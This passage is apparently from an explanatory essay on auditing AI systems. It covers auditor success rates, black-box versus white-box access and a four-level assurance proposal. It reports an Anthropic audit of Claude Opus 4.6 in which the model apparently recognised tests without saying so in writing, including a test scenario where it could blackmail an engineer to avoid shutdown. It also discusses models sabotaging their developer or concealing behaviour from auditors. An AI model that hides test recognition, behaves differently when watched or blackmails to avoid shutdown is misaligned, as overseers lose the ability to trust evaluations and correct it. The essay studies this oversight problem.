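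Auditors also differ greatly in their ability to find failures. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in an AI system with and without help from another AI. The help raised their average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2% of attempts, but 35 of them found no failures either way. An audit report by any of those 35 would have listed no failures, and a user would have had no way to know whether the system was sound or the auditor had missed its failures.

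These rates limit how much a clean report can reassure anyone. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden fault and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If she finds 58% of the faults, the best rate in AuditBench, a clean report should lower a user's estimate of the risk from 10% to about 4.5%. If she finds 22%, as with the hardest models, the estimate should fall only to about 8%. Real auditors sometimes raise false alarms, which don't make a clean report much less reassuring but do make an accusation harder to act on.

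### How much access an audit needs

Auditors have "black-box" access when they can only give a system inputs and see its outputs, and "white-box" access when they can also examine its internal workings. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and emphasises its advantages, which are that auditors can question a system repeatedly and see what it does instead of relying on what its developer says about it.

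The AuditBench results may seem to favour black-box access, since varied questioning found more faults than tools that looked inside. But even extensive questioning can't establish that a failure is very rare. If an auditor runs n independent tests and sees no failures, there is a simple approximation for the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

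After 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can say that the system probably fails less than once in 1,000 uses. An assistant that answers a million questions a day could still fail up to 1,000 times daily. The result also applies only to questions like the ones she asked. If a model misbehaves only with Anthropic's researchers, 3,000 conversations with other people would not reveal the misbehavior.

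Another difficulty is that a model may behave differently during a test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the model responds to a test as it would to a real user, and Anthropic found reason to question whether its own models do.

### What Anthropic claims about Claude Opus 4.6

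Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Anthropic used its new tool for describing activations in a safety audit of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report some of the findings. Developers publish such findings in system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests. Readers need to separate the developer's claims from what others have confirmed.

One finding explained why early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The data is strong evidence for the explanation because it doesn't depend on the tool. If Anthropic then corrected the data, users benefited from the explanation without seeing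 it.

The tool also found signs that the model sometimes recognised tests without saying so in writing. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who is having an affair plans to shut it down, so it could blackmail him. In one run it didn't, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the tool described the model as treating the scenario as artificial. In ten of 16 sets of tests, the tool found signs of such recognition in more than 5% of conversations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it in writing.

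This evidence is less direct because nobody can observe what a model "believes". When the researchers rewrote test questions to sound more like real ones, the signs generally became less frequent, as expected if the tool was measuring recognition. But the tool also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations. With such a small sample, the false alarm rate could be as high as about 14%, so a figure just above 5% may mean little.

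Treutlein and colleagues make a third claim, that Anthropic's audits would probably catch a current Claude model that openly tried to sabotage the company. Their tests on five models support this only weakly and did not include models that concealed what they were doing.

Anthropic's researchers produced the evidence for all three claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their tool by several methods, but they did the checking themselves. Anthropic released the code and versions of the tool for models that anyone can download, so outsiders can test whether it works in general. But outsiders can't repeat the findings on Opus 4.6, because they would need its activations and, for the language problem, its training data.

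Still, the finding about tests is a good argument for Casper and colleagues' position. In those seven sets, an outside auditor who saw only the model's answers and written reasoning would have found no sign that the model might be treating the questions as a test. Examining the model's internals may therefore be most useful for judging how far to trust a test's results, even if it is no better than questioning the model for finding faults.

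### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of companies that develop the most capable AI. They argue that publishing more information can't justify trust by itself, because important details must stay confidential and are hard to interpret without expertise. Auditors would see confidential material and publish their conclusions for everyone else. Each audit would state one of four levels of assurance to show how thoroughly the auditors looked.

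| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, mainly questioning the model | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the model's workings | Careless safety work and selective reporting of results | Sophisticated fraud and problems in areas the auditors did not sample | $1 million or more |
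| 3. High | Several years, with full access to models and records | Most concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable then. They expected level 2 to become possible by mid-2026, and the others perhaps in 2027 if companies and governments invested enough. They recommended level 1 for all developers of the most capable AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

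Those recommended levels would probably catch honest mistakes more often than fraud, because auditors at level 1 largely accept what the company tells them. The researchers who audited Opus 4.6 had deeper access than a level 1 auditor would get, including to activations and training data, but they worked for Anthropic, the company they were auditing. Their audit would not count on this scale, which applies to outsiders.

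Cost need not be an obstacle for a popular product, since a $1 million audit of a chatbot with 100 million users would cost one cent per user. A shortage of qualified auditors may be more of a problem. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors without lowering standards among the most urgent challenges. Some of these researchers work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have experience with audits but also stand to gain if more are done.

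### Who pays, what they publish and what users learn

Developers who let outsiders see confidential information usually do so under individual contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish. A company can therefore choose an auditor it expects to be lenient, as the factories in Gujarat could.

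The proposal would restrict this. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. An official body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. But the money would not have to come from someone other than the company until level 3. That seems too late, because an auditor who hopes to be hired again has the most room to be lenient at level 1, where so much depends on accepting what the company says. A common fund like Gujarat's could pay for level 1 audits as easily as for level 3.

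Under the proposal, boards, executives and sometimes regulators would see the full report, and the public might see a summary. A user who doesn't read the summary would learn at most that an audit took place and at what level. The level could easily mislead her, because it reflects the auditors' confidence in their conclusion, not whether the conclusion is favourable. In a level 3 audit, the auditors could find with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, but many people would probably take "level 3" on a product as a mark of safety.

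What an audit examines matters too. One of the paper's example conclusions for level 1 is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Users can't tell from that whether the assistant gives correct answers about medicines. The proposal covers errors that harm users, but a particular audit may not.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, for instance after a major update. The man who asked about his two medicines would not notice that a report on a website had expired, but he would notice if the company had to stop the assistant from answering medical questions until it passed a new audit.
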